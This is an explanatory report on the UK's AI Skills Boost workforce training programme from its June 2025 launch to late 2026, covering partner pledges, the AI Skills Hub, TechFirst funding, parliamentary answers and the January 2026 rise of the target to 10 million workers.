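# The UK AI Skills Boost programme from June 2025 to January 2026

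## What AI Skills Boost is and who runs it

AI Skills Boost is a partnership between the UK government and a group of companies, business associations and public bodies. It aims to give 10 million UK workers skills in using artificial intelligence by 2030. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, announced the partnership at London Tech Week in June 2025. It began with eleven companies and a target of 7.5 million workers. On 28 January 2026 the government raised the target to 10 million and added more partners, including the National Health Service (NHS) and techUK, the British technology industry's trade association.

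The programme mainly teaches people to use AI rather than build it. The UK government's launch release of June 2025, *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*, said the training would focus on helping workers in many kinds of job use chatbots and similar systems. The introductory courses that followed in January 2026 are free to every adult in the UK. Some take under 20 minutes, according to the government's *Free AI training for all*, and they cover tasks such as drafting text and routine administration. The government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer published the same day, gives the programme three purposes: to help workers adapt as AI tools spread, to direct support to the groups that most need it, and to raise productivity by getting more of the economy to use AI.

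### The partnership, the website and TechFirst

Press coverage and official documents often run AI Skills Boost together with two other things, the AI Skills Hub and TechFirst.

AI Skills Boost is an agreement between the UK government and a group of companies that includes a target. The companies promised to provide free training materials for five years, and the government promised to convene the companies and track progress.

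The AI Skills Hub is a website that lists AI courses and links to them. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research and innovation, signed the contract for it with the accounting and consulting firm PwC in December 2024, half a year before Starmer announced the partnership. PwC said in *Innovate UK Launches AI Skills Hub to turbocharge growth in critical industries* (2025) that the site would focus at first on agriculture and food processing, construction, the creative industries, and transport, logistics and warehousing. PwC published that release a week after Starmer promised to train 7.5 million workers, but did not mention the promise in it. The government did not make the Hub the public entrance to AI Skills Boost until January 2026.

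TechFirst is a £187 million government programme, mainly for school pupils, students and researchers, and its four strands account for the whole sum. Starmer announced it on the same day as the 7.5 million target, and the launch release led with TechFirst and added the worker training "alongside". The confusion between TechFirst and AI Skills Boost probably started there. The January 2026 release mixed the two again by announcing TechFirst money for local tech jobs in the middle of the news about AI Skills Boost.

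Mistakes about the Hub are easy to find. The OECD's *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, called it "a flagship component" of TechFirst and credited it to 23 major technology companies, although the partners include the NHS, two government departments and several business associations. *UK Government aims to upskill 10 million workers with AI skills hub* (2026), in the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood, wrongly reported that the Hub itself had delivered one million courses. PwC's own release of 28 January 2026 said that only a little over 2,000 people had registered on the site in its first seven months. The million is a total that the eleven founding companies reported for their own training, wherever it took place.

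The government has also used the terms inconsistently. Its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), describes AI Skills Boost as a "platform". In June 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, called it a "campaign" and told Parliament that the Hub "hosts" it, in an answer reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. An MP had asked how many courses people had taken through the Hub. Narayan gave the number of learners registered on the Hub and then the million courses of the wider programme, which a quick reader could easily mistake for the number taken through the Hub.

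### Who does what

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the programme until the summer of 2026. It set the target, recruited the partners, collected their completion figures and answered for the programme in Parliament. The courses come from the partners rather than DSIT. Most partners are large technology companies that already offered their own training.

Skills England, a government agency that works with employers on training policy, has a smaller and more technical role. It wrote the "AI foundation skills for work" benchmark for the introductory courses and checked a selection of company courses against it. Anyone who completes a course that meets the benchmark receives a virtual badge, according to the agency's chair, Phil Smith, in *AI Skills Boost* (2026).

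The Hub is managed separately. It began as part of BridgeAI, a programme that encourages companies to adopt AI. Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that supports business innovation, runs BridgeAI with £100 million from UKRI and Innovate UK, according to Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* (2026). In the contract notice, UKRI (2025) described the Hub's main task as the "systematic archiving" of training providers and training material, which is much closer to compiling a catalogue than to running a national training drive.

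PwC built and maintains the Hub, researches which courses to list, and runs events to attract users. On 28 January 2026 it also gained the title of "delivery partner" for AI Skills Boost. The title can mislead because most of the training the government counts reaches learners through the other companies rather than through PwC's website.

### From the Action Plan to the G7 aim

The government presents AI Skills Boost as a result of the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a set of 50 recommendations that the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford drew up at its request. The plan came out on 13 January 2025, and Starmer endorsed it and promised to take its recommendations forward.

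The programme's connection to the plan is looser than ministers suggest. The plan's skills proposals dealt largely with specialists. *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a summary by BCS, the professional body for computing, lists as a key finding that the UK would need to train "tens of thousands" of additional AI professionals. Multiverse, a training company that later joined the partnership, published a summary also called *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. It lists recommendations to measure the skills gap, attract skilled workers from abroad and ensure that the government's lifelong learning programme was ready for AI. The last of these comes closest to mass training for ordinary workers, but it is not a promise to train 7.5 million of them, which came five months later.

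Clifford's plan also called on the government to spread the use of AI across the economy, a goal with a closer link to training. By January 2026 ministers wanted Britain to become the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. If firms hold back from AI partly because their staff do not know how to use it, then training the staff should speed up adoption. The Federation of Small Businesses, one of the new partners, reported that 46% of small businesses say they lack the skills or knowledge to use AI well, which gives this reasoning some support. It is harder to say whether a short online course supplies what those businesses lack.

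By the end of 2025 the government was routinely citing the worker target as part of the Action Plan. Narayan did so in a parliamentary answer on 17 December, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Starmer's list of achievements in the January 2026 progress report began with the million courses.

### A name from January 2026

The programme had no public name for its first seven months. In June 2025 the government called it a "government-industry partnership", both in the launch release and in *Tech giants join government to kick off plans*, its account of the first talks with the companies. In early December Narayan called it a "joint commitment with industry leaders", as Parallel Parliament's *Training* (2025) records. On 14 January 2026, in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he described the partnership and then the Hub,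 as separate efforts, and still gave the partnership no title.

Two weeks later, on 28 January 2026, Smith wrote that DSIT had "today unveiled" AI Skills Boost. The name does not appear in the earlier official statements. Barclays and IBM must have known it slightly sooner, because they used it in the quotations they supplied for the announcement. Other partners evidently had not updated their wording. In the same release, the UK head of Salesforce referred to the "AI Skills Taskforce" and the UK head of Cognizant to the "AI Upskilling Partnership". Salesforce and Accenture still gave the target as 7.5 million, as did PwC in its own release that day. Intuit repeated its June 2025 quotation word for word.

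Some sources apply the name AI Skills Boost to events from before the name existed. The government's explainer says the Prime Minister announced AI Skills Boost in June 2025, and Computer Weekly's *UK government signs more partners to boost AI skills across the country* dates its introduction to the same month. That date fits if the name means the partnership. Smith, however, used the name only for a package of free short courses that meet the Skills England benchmark, and the government launched that package in January 2026. The companies reported their million completions before the launch, so the headline figure covers the partnership's first seven months and doesn't measure demand for the courses that the public now associates with the name.

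### Timeline

- **16 December 2024:** UKRI concludes the contract with PwC for the AI Skills Hub.
- **13 January 2025:** The government publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan.
- **9 June 2025:** Starmer announces the partnership to train 7.5 million workers, and TechFirst with it.
- **16 June 2025:** Innovate UK and PwC launch the AI Skills Hub at a BridgeAI event in London.
- **28 January 2026:** DSIT introduces the name AI Skills Boost, raises the target to 10 million and puts the first benchmarked courses on the Hub.
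- **8 June 2026:** The government announces the programme's "next phase" at London Tech Week, as ICAEW (2026), the chartered accountants' professional body, reported. ICAEW and the software company Adobe are among the new "strategic partners".

### Which department runs it now

Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, replaced Starmer as Prime Minister on 20 July 2026, six weeks after that last announcement, and abolished DSIT within days. Because of the change of Prime Minister, the June 2025 launch release on GOV.UK, the government's website, now carries a notice placing it under the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The notice does not mean that the programme has been cancelled.

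Burnham divided DSIT's work among three departments. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Much of the digital work went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The fact sheet does not mention AI Skills Boost, so the programme's new department has to be inferred from later evidence.

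Government statements from late 2026 mostly suggest that the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) now run AI Skills Boost together. On 3 November, the two departments jointly announced a fund for AI training in Barnsley (Cabinet Office, *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders*, 2026). The AI minister who spoke for the fund, Narayan, had answered for AI Skills Boost at DSIT. On 1 December, BIST said its new help for small firms would build on programmes including AI Skills Boost (*Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses*, 2026). But neither announcement names a department in charge, and a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions, Andrew Western, confirmed on 16 November that the aim was still 10 million workers by 2030 (UK Parliament, *Employment*, 2026). TechFirst has moved to the culture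 and digital department, which led the October announcement of its national rollout.

### The available evidence

The evidence for the programme's growth varies widely in quality. Official announcements are good evidence of what ministers promised and who joined, but having more partners does not necessarily mean more training. The companies' completion counts are more direct evidence of training. They could show that it is happening on a large scale, but not how many people it has reached, because someone who finishes three courses is counted three times. Outsiders cannot check the counts because the government declines to publish figures by company or course, citing commercial sensitivity.

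The contract and the registration figures for the Hub are easier to interpret. They show what the state bought and how many people opened an account, although a registered learner may never finish a course. Anyone can also open the courses to see whether the links work and what a learner would find.

Surveys can show how many workers feel able to use AI and, if repeated, whether that number is rising. They cannot easily show whether AI Skills Boost caused a rise, because so many people are picking up AI tools without it. The government's economic estimates are even weaker evidence of growth, because they are based on the assumption that the training succeeds. Testing that assumption would require comparing people who took the courses with similar people who did not. The government said in January 2026 that it would monitor the programme to measure its economic returns more accurately, and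 Enterprise Nation, a small-business network that joined in June, has described taking part in discussions with DSIT about evaluation. For now, the closest substitute is research on other training schemes, which can suggest what short courses tend to achieve but cannot show the effect of this programme.

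## The June 2025 launch: 7.5 million workers, eleven companies and £187 million

Starmer (2025), in *Prime Minister’s remarks at London Tech Week 2025*, opened the event on 9 June by announcing that eleven major companies would join the government in training 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030. The plan took up one sentence near the end of the speech, after stroke scans, the war in Ukraine, old planning documents and a £1 billion investment in computing power. Part of his case for it was that public fear of AI was a far greater obstacle to adoption than regulation. He also described skills as a worry that businesses, workers and parents share.

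In its launch release, the UK government said 7.5 million workers were around 20% of the UK workforce. The companies' free materials were meant for workers in businesses of every size. Besides general training in using chatbots, the government promised material for particular industries, such as healthcare, finance and manufacturing.

To reach 7.5 million by the end of 2030, the partnership would have to train about 1.4 million workers a year. Google, one of the eleven companies, trained a little over 1.2 million people in a decade through its free Digital Garage scheme, according to Google's *Unlocking Britain’s next era of productivity*. Eleven companies with online courses might manage the faster pace, but the launch release included no yearly milestones and no share of the total for each company, so it is hard to tell how the government arrived at the number.

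### The first meeting with the companies

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, met the companies on Friday 13 June. The government had said at the launch that they would discuss how to hit the target and agree terms of reference, the document that sets out what a group is for and how it works. They seem to have done only part of this. In its account of the talks, the government wrote that the partnership had agreed a programme of work and had "worked towards agreeing terms of reference" and a schedule of regular meetings to help track progress. It published neither the terms nor the schedule with that account.

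The group also discussed what skills workers would need in future and how to make training easier to get. According to UKTN's *Big Tech backs plan to AI upskill a fifth of the workforce* (2025), the companies would make varying commitments to train their own UK staff. DSIT's first count, published in January 2026, included courses that the partners' own employees had completed, although most readers would take the government's June description of free materials for businesses across the country to mean training for other companies' staff. BT and Accenture are large employers, so including partners' staff could make a material difference to the total.

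### What the eleven companies pledged

Every company signed up to the shared commitment on free materials, but their additional contributions in June 2025 varied widely. The table combines the companies' statements in the UK government's two June releases with separate announcements by SAS and Salesforce.

| Company | What it offered or said in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Accenture | Support for the aim, and its experience in digital training; no specific offer |
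| Amazon | Three existing schemes, free to learners: AWS Educate, AWS Skill Builder and the Skills to Jobs Tech Alliance |
| Barclays | Support for AI education "at a national scale"; no specific offer |
| BT | Training for its own staff, and a hope of helping the wider workforce too |
| Google | To apply the lessons of its AI Works research; no specific offer |
| IBM | Targeted modules from SkillsBuild, its existing training programme |
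| Intuit | To spread knowledge of AI tools among small businesses; no specific offer |
| Microsoft | One million people trained in AI skills by the end of 2025, and "millions more" through the partnership |
| Sage | AI training resources for workers |
| Salesforce | $2.35 million in grants to organisations that teach digital and AI skills |
| SAS | Free training materials for businesses, and access to its AI experts |

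Only Microsoft gave a number of people it would help, and its pledge of one million dated from October 2023. Clare Barclay, who then ran Microsoft in the UK, promised that the company would by 2025 help a million people gain the AI skills they needed to start or move into a technology career, according to Microsoft's *Getting ready for the AI economy* (2023). Its partners included charities that work with jobseekers and young people. Her successor, Hardman, repeated the figure in *Skilling up* in April 2025, with a deadline of the end of the year, and described training for students at a group of Yorkshire colleges. At London Tech Week he told the audience that Microsoft was "already committed" to the pledge, according to Microsoft's *London Tech Week* (2025).

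The wording of the pledge then changed. In the government's launch release, Hardman spoke of training a million people "this year". Five days later the government described the same pledge as a million *workers* by the end of the year, and UKTN reported that Microsoft had agreed to it in support of the new plan. These descriptions made a pledge of about two years, open to students and people out of work, look like a promise to train a million employees in one year. Microsoft appears to have met the original pledge. Informa Engage's *Skilling Plays a Vital Role in the AI Transformation*, an undated promotional page, puts the number trained in the UK at over a million, through schools and universities as well as businesses. The page also describes training "another 7.5 million people" as Microsoft's own goal, although that is the target for the whole partnership.

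Amazon also had a UK target, though it left it out of its June statement. At a London event on 30 April 2025, Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing arm, promised AI skills to 100,000 people in the UK by 2030. The pledge is reported in ITPro's *AWS to give AI skills to 100,000 people in the UK* and listed in Amazon's fact sheet on its UK business. Amazon planned to reach these people through the Skills to Jobs Tech Alliance, one of the three schemes it offered to the partnership six weeks later. It had earlier promised free AI training to 2 million people worldwide by 2025. Futurum Group's *IBM Pledges To Bring Free AI Training to 2 Million Workers* describes a global pledge of the same size by IBM, due by the end of 2026, but neither company's global pledge included a figure for the UK.

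Microsoft's million and Amazon's 100,000 add up to 1.1 million people, or about 15% of the target. The other 85% was not attributed to any particular company. Even the 15% is an overestimate, because some of those people were not workers and Microsoft had presumably trained many of them before June 2025.

Google's contribution also began before the launch. In April, *AI's potential to tackle the UK's productivity puzzle* (Weinstein, 2025) presented the AI Works findings, with the estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the UK economy if workers took it up. Weinstein repeated the figure in both of the government's June releases. Google did set a training target in July, when its cloud business said it would train up to 100,000 civil servants in technology and AI by 2030. *Google Cloud to upskill 100,000 civil servants in tech & AI* (Hill, 2025) reported that this plan belonged to a different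 agreement with the government, aimed at making one in ten officials a technology expert.

SAS listed two free online courses it already ran, one on data literacy and one on trustworthy AI. Salesforce's grants were new money, but they went to organisations such as Big Education, Catch22 and Urban Synergy, whose work covers digital skills and science careers as well as AI.

The pledges could still help workers, because existing courses are quick to offer and a worker may never have heard of them, even one like SkillsBuild that IBM has run for years. In *Turning our AI skills ambition into action* (2025), published on the day of the launch, the trade association techUK argued along similar lines that businesses already offered plenty of training, but that someone needed to bring it together so that learners could be confident it was worth their time. It wanted an updated version of the Skills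 Toolkit, a government collection of online courses from 2020. Salesforce asked for something similar that week, a national online platform combining courses from industry and training providers. Innovate UK and PwC launched the AI Skills Hub a few days later.

If Microsoft would have trained the same people without the partnership, counting them shows how much training Microsoft does but very little about what the government's announcement achieved. To measure the announcement's effect, DSIT would have needed each company's training figures from before June 2025, but it published no such baseline with the launch.

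### NVIDIA's separate agreement

NVIDIA, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, is not one of the eleven. People understandably think it is, because the UK government named it first among the companies backing its "skills drive" in the summary at the top of the launch release, in the same bullet point as the 7.5 million workers. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also shared the stage with Starmer that day, and his was the first company quotation in the release.

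Huang said NVIDIA would help train the next generation of AI developers, who build AI systems, whereas the partnership was for workers who use them. NVIDIA and the government signed two memorandums of understanding, one on a national supply of AI talent and the other on university research into AI for advanced communications networks. The company also agreed to expand its AI laboratory in Bristol. Starmer thanked NVIDIA separately, after announcing the eleven companies, and the government's official list, published on 14 June, does not include it.

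The Law Gazette nonetheless counted NVIDIA among the eleven, and the government in effect did too. In the government's *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*, released on 29 October 2025, Skills England described the 7.5 million target as the work of a partnership "with NVIDIA, Google, IBM and Microsoft". Later in the release, it named only Google, IBM and Microsoft as suppliers of free materials.

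### Where the £187 million went

The £187 million belonged to TechFirst. The UK government divided it into four strands:

- **TechYouth, £24 million:** lessons and activities in technology for a million pupils over three years, in every secondary school in the UK, with an online platform and a local organisation to run the work in each region.
- **TechGrad, £96.8 million:** scholarships for 1,000 British undergraduates a year in subjects such as AI, cyber security and computer science, along with 100 places on research master's degrees and 100 "elite" AI scholarships.
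- **TechExpert, £48.4 million:** up to £10,000 in extra funding for each of 500 British PhD students who do research in technology.
- **TechLocal, £18 million:** seed money to help small businesses and regional innovators develop technology products and adopt AI.

These strands add up to £187.2 million, so none of the money was for the 7.5 million workers. TechLocal came closest, since it was meant to help small firms adopt AI, but the government described it as funding for businesses and their products. The government later increased TechLocal's budget and redirected it to filling local tech jobs. In his speech, Starmer gave the total as £185 million, probably because he misspoke or rounded the figure.

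The split in funding is surprising for a programme the government promoted as opening doors for a million schoolchildren. TechYouth, which the government called the flagship, gets about 13% of the money, or £24 per pupil. More than three quarters goes to TechGrad and TechExpert, which together will support a few thousand students. Paying 500 TechExpert students £10,000 each once would cost £5 million, so TechExpert's £48.4 million presumably covers several years of payments or other costs as well.

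### Who pays for the workers' courses

The companies pay for the partnership's courses. Narayan said on 20 April 2026, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament, that "our industry partners deliver these courses at no cost to government". An MP had asked how the government assesses outside providers that it pays to deliver AI training. Narayan replied that it monitors and evaluates all the AI training it funds, including university conversion courses, apprenticeships and Skills Bootcamps. He said only that the government "continues to track delivery" when describing how it monitors the partnership's courses.

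When the state buys training, officials have to show what it bought, and they can write reporting requirements into the contract. DSIT is in a weaker position to demand detailed data or an evaluation from the companies in this partnership because they are giving the training away. The companies also have commercial reasons to do so, since someone who learns AI on Microsoft's or Google's tools may well go on to use them at work.

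"No cost" refers only to the courses. Public money paid for the AI Skills Hub, under UKRI's contract with PwC, and for the DSIT and Skills England officials who worked on the programme. This spending is separate from the £187 million.

### How the money became attached to the workers

The government announced both programmes in one release, and its summary listed them together as parts of a single "skills drive". It also said that TechFirst would "train up people of all ages and backgrounds", although three of its four strands are for pupils and university students. A journalist reading that sentence quickly could reasonably conclude that TechFirst covered workers.

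Several news reports confused the £187 million TechFirst programme for students with the plan to train 7.5 million workers. ITPro's *'A major step forward'* described TechFirst as a programme to give "young people and workers" access to AI training. Werner (2025), in *UK Launches £187 Million AI Skills Drive to Equip 1 Million Students*, put "Millions of Workers" in the headline beside the sum. The text of UKTN's *Government launches £187m TechFirst programme* separated the two with the word "alongside", but the headline left out the plan for workers. AFP's story, which ran as The Peninsula's *UK launches AI skills drive for workers and schoolchildren* (2025), correctly described a plan with technology companies for 7.5 million workers and, separately, £187 million for secondary school students. Microsoft also correctly described the £187 million as money for young people in schools and universities.

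The government had not budgeted the £187 million for workers, so dividing it by 7.5 million to get about £25 per worker is no basis for calling the programme either miserly or excellent value. A fairer criticism is that the government set a target for a fifth of the workforce but announced no public money to meet it.

Kyle may have added to the confusion the day after the launch. In *Peter Kyle's speech at London Tech Week 2025*, Kyle (2025) described the "national skills drive" as a chance for over a million students to start careers in AI. He did not mention the 7.5 million workers, although he was due to discuss them with the companies three days later.

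### What ministers told Parliament before the expansion

Ministers often cited the target in the months that followed. In the House of Lords on 3 November 2025, Lord Evans of Rainow, a Conservative, asked what the government was doing to speed up AI training for people already in work (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lord Leong, answering for the government, pointed to the AI Skills Hub and the partnership with eleven companies. Evans suggested a more ambitious national programme modelled on the Open University, which has offered degrees by distance learning since Harold Wilson's time. Leong spoke warmly of Wilson and then turned to student finance.

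Two other peers asked about the content of the training. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, was worried about digital bootcamps, which the government had handed to local authorities. He asked what AI teaching the bootcamps would have to include, and suggested AI literacy and critical thinking as a minimum. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, doubted that any fixed set of skills would keep a worker productive while the technology changed so fast. Leong answered both by repeating that 7.5 million workers would get training.

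Camrose's doubt was the more serious of the two for a programme with a 2030 deadline. Lessons in using a particular chatbot in 2025 may be of little use by then, and a worker counted as trained in the first year could need training again before the last. A government could teach more durable habits, such as checking an AI system's output, or expect people to come back for further courses. Leong mentioned research on skills gaps and work to map routes into AI jobs, but he did not say how the partnership would keep its training current.

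Baroness Lloyd of Effra repeated the target in written answers on 14 November and 10 December, published by Parallel Parliament and UK Parliament. The first answer was to a question about employees of small and medium-sized businesses. On 3 December Narayan replied to an MP who had asked whether the government had considered funding industry training programmes in AI. In his reply, published by Parallel Parliament, he cited the commitment with Microsoft, Amazon and Google but did not mention that it came with no government funding. He did mention £5 million for local skills and AI adoption in each AI Growth Zone, an area the government has chosen for data centres.

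Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as Technology Secretary, took questions in the Commons on 17 December. When the Labour MP Tony Vaughan asked her about AI skills for young people, she began with TechFirst and its million pupils, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Skills* (2025). She mentioned the 7.5 million workers when the discussion turned to jobs that AI might automate, and she kept the two programmes clearly apart. Another minister had also kept them apart in the Lords two days earlier, according to Westminster Brief's *Technology Adoption Review*. Westminster Brief reports Kendall saying that the training would happen "over the course of the next five years", which extended the deadline a little, to December 2030 if counted from that date. The companies' five years of free materials, counted from the launch, end in June 2030.

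Neither Leong nor Kendall gave a progress figure. Narayan did not give one either on 14 January 2026, seven months after the launch, when he told an MP in an answer on Parallel Parliament that the training would be "free at the point of use". The most likely explanation is that ministers may have had no combined figure until January 2026, when the companies shared the data with DSIT that the UK government used for its first published total. If so, by mid-December the regular meetings meant to track progress had not produced a number that a minister could use in Parliament.

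### What the pledge commits anyone to

Neither of the June 2025 releases defines a trained worker. The government used several phrases interchangeably: workers would "gain essential AI skills", companies would "train" them, and a fifth of the workforce would be "supported with" skills. It set no minimum course length and did not require a test. It also did not say whether a person had to be in work, or how to count someone who took courses from two companies.

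These choices could change the result by millions. If the companies record 7.5 million completed courses by 2030 and the average learner finishes three, they will have reached 2.5 million people, a third of the target. Counting each person once would avoid that problem, but someone who watched a short video would still count the same as someone who spent months learning data science. The government would learn more from a test of skill, but far fewer people would probably pass one than finish a course. In its announcement, SAS cited an estimate that at least 7 million UK workers had already used generative AI at work, so if that were enough to count, the country would have almost reached the target before the partnership trained anyone.

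The government could have decided to count people instead of courses, and set a minimum, while leaving the rest of the definition loose. Both would have been easier to settle before the companies began reporting. A loose definition made some sense at the start because the eleven companies teach very different things, from bookkeeping software to machine learning, and a strict standard might have excluded some of them. Nurses and software engineers also need different courses.

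The companies' firmest obligation is to keep their materials free for five years, which anyone can check. The 7.5 million target is the government's, and none of the companies promised to train a stated share of it. If the total falls short in 2030, Google and Sage will not have broken a commitment, and Microsoft can cite the million people it had promised to train before the partnership existed.

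The government chose its measure after the training had begun. In January 2026 it reported completed courses, which ranged from introductory lessons to advanced machine learning, but still did not say what would make a worker "upskilled". Narayan's June 2026 answer about the Hub did not clarify this (UK Parliament, 2026). The MP had also asked how DSIT tracked the number of individuals taking courses, but Narayan did not describe a method or say how many people the programme had trained.

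## The January 2026 expansion: 10 million workers and thirteen new partners

Liz Kendall raised the target to 10 million workers on 28 January 2026 in a speech at Bloomberg's London headquarters, her first on AI since becoming Technology Secretary. At least 2 million of these workers are to come from small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees. The deadline remained 2030. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026) confirms that the new figure replaced the earlier target of 7.5 million.

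Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, linked the training to the risk to jobs much more directly than Starmer had in June. She argued that Britain should compete at putting AI to use rather than try to outdo the United States or China in building data centres. She told the audience that some jobs would go, mentioned people's worries about entry-level work in finance and law, and presented the training as part of the government's help. An introductory course in drafting documents with a chatbot may well help an office worker keep up with colleagues, but someone whose job has gone will probably need longer retraining.

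The government also declared every adult in the UK eligible for the free courses. IBM and Amazon already offered free training to anyone with an internet connection, so the new benefit was a selection of short courses that met the Skills England benchmark. Students and pensioners can take the courses too, although the target covers only workers.

### The AI and the Future of Work Unit

In the same speech, Kendall announced a new team in DSIT, the AI and the Future of Work Unit, which she said would bring together work from the Treasury and the departments for business, education, and work and pensions. Its job is to study how AI affects the economy and employment, and to advise ministers on when to bring in new policies.

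The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) had already recommended a unit of this kind in its Pissarides Review, a long study of technology and working life, according to IFOW's *DSIT Announcement* (2026). Patrick Vallance, the science minister, spoke at the launch of the review's final report in January 2025, so the government had a year to consider the proposal.

A panel of outside experts advises the unit. The first members the government named were the economists Diane Coyle and Daniel Susskind, Abigail Gilbert of IFOW, Naomi Weir of the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), and Mike Clancy, who leads the trade union Prospect. Kendall said the Trades Union Congress had also agreed to take part. Clancy asked for a coordinated workforce plan in his statement. He worried that employers who cut junior and graduate jobs now because of AI would later run short of experienced staff.

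The government asked the unit to study the effect of AI on jobs, not to evaluate AI Skills Boost, and DSIT kept responsibility for monitoring the training. In June 2026 the government added an AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson, to track how AI is changing jobs and growth. At the same time, more than 30 organisations agreed to share data and insights on how they use AI at work and support their staff, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. They include Accenture, BT, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce and SAS, all founding partners of AI Skills Boost. What they share could eventually provide useful evidence about training, but probably little about the 2 million SME workers, because most of the signatories are large employers.

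### Public employers and departments

All eleven founding partners were companies, but only four of the thirteen partners that joined in January are companies (Cisco, Cognizant, Multiverse and Pax8). The other nine are public bodies and membership organisations, most of which are more useful for recruiting learners than for creating courses.

The public bodies are the NHS, the Department for Education, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and the Local Government Association, which represents councils. A large public employer can give its staff paid time to train, build a course into induction or make one compulsory. Google and Microsoft have no such power over those staff. Public employers are probably AI Skills Boost's best chance of reaching people who would never look for an AI course themselves.

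The NHS matters most of the thirteen new partners because of its size. The UK government called it Britain's biggest employer and said NHS workers would be among those to benefit. The announcement included statements from ten of the new partners, but none from the NHS or the two government departments. The NHS therefore joined without publicly promising to train a given number of staff, start by a given date or set aside working hours for the courses. The government listed the partner only as "NHS", but the NHS consists of more than 200 separate employers and the four nations of the UK run their health services separately, so it is unclear who would have to organise the training.

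The Local Government Association's chair, Louise Gittins, was a little more specific, saying councils could encourage people to take the foundation courses locally and train residents, businesses and their own staff. But the association cannot order councils to do this, and many are short of money.

The Department for Education and DWP are odd partners in an agreement between government and industry, since both are part of the government and counting them lengthens the list of new partners without adding anyone from outside. They can still be useful. DWP runs the jobcentres, which could send people to the courses. The ONS (2026), the UK's national statistics office, counted almost 1.7 million people in August 2026 who were claiming benefits mainly because they were unemployed, and a short course might help some of them find work.

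### Business bodies and techUK

Five of the new partners represent businesses: the British Chambers of Commerce, the CBI, the Federation of Small Businesses, the Institute of Directors and techUK. Of the first four, only the CBI said what it would do. Weir said the CBI would point businesses to training resources and arrange for business leaders to learn from one another. The British Chambers of Commerce and the Federation of Small Businesses explained why their members need training, and the Institute of Directors said it was pleased to join.

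Passing on a link could matter for small firms. Enterprise Nation surveyed 1,320 small UK businesses and reported in June 2026 that only 22% of owners would turn to the government for advice on technology. Most would ask their accountant first. An owner who ignores a minister's speech might therefore read an email from the Federation of Small Businesses. Even then, several steps remain before an employee finishes a course.

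techUK's undertaking was broad. Its chief executive, Julian David, said it would work with industry and government to help equip 10 million people to use AI, and that its members had the expertise to build and deliver the training. He gave no number for techUK's own contribution. The association's membership also overlaps heavily with the existing partnership: all eleven founding partners were already members, as techUK (2026) pointed out in its own account of joining. It may bring in other members who have courses to offer, but the largest suppliers were there before it.

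techUK had wanted the government to bring existing courses together, and it welcomed AI Skills Boost for doing so. In the same article it argued that the focus must now move from basic digital skills to advanced qualifications that people can build up in stages and that prepare them for particular work. The courses the government launched that day were basic ones, some of them shorter than a lunch break. On this point techUK was asking for a considerably more ambitious programme than the one it had joined.

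### The four suppliers

Cisco, a networking equipment maker, gave the largest figure for UK learners of any new partner. Its Networking Academy has trained close to 600,000 people in the UK since 1998, or about 21,000 a year, in digital skills generally rather than AI. Cisco promised "many more to come" but did not say how many.

Cognizant, an IT services company, cited its worldwide training scheme, Synapse, and a $1 billion investment in AI, but did not give the UK share of either. Pax8 sells cloud software to small businesses through the firms that manage their IT. Those firms already advise these businesses on technology, so they could be a good way to reach the SME workers in the target, but Pax8 said only that it looked forward to helping.

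Euan Blair, the founder of Multiverse, which sells training to employers, described the aim as making the UK the most "AI literate" country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Kendall's stated aim was for Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. The two aims would need different evidence, because a country could teach millions of people about AI while its firms were slow to buy and use it.

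None of the thirteen new partners published the number of workers it would train. The biggest training figure in the announcement came from Darren Hardman of Microsoft, a founding partner, who said it had already trained more than 1.5 million people in AI in the UK. The whole partnership had reported only about a million completed courses since June, so Microsoft must have trained at least half a million of those people outside that count, probably before June.

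### Why the government raised the target

The UK government said that the new partners, particularly the NHS, enabled it to raise the programme's ambition to 10 million workers. More partners would help the programme reach and train more workers.

This is arithmetically plausible. The increase was 2.5 million workers, and the ONS estimated that 6.21 million people worked in the public sector in June 2026. Training about 40% of them would supply the whole increase. Over the full period, from June 2025 to the end of 2030, the programme would need to train about 1.8 million workers a year, up from about 1.4 million.

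These partners' contributions do not simply add to those of the founding companies, because both may reach the same people. A nurse could already take an IBM course in June 2025. If her hospital now persuades her to take it, the programme gains a learner only if she would not have found the course anyway, and IBM and the NHS cannot both count her towards the total. To justify an extra 2.5 million, the government would have needed an estimate of how many people would take part only because of the new partners, but it did not publish one.

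The minimum for SMEs, a fifth of the target, is also rather low given that SMEs provide more than half of private-sector jobs in the UK. The government could meet it while training workers in large organisations at a much higher rate, which would do little for the smaller businesses that are furthest behind in using AI.

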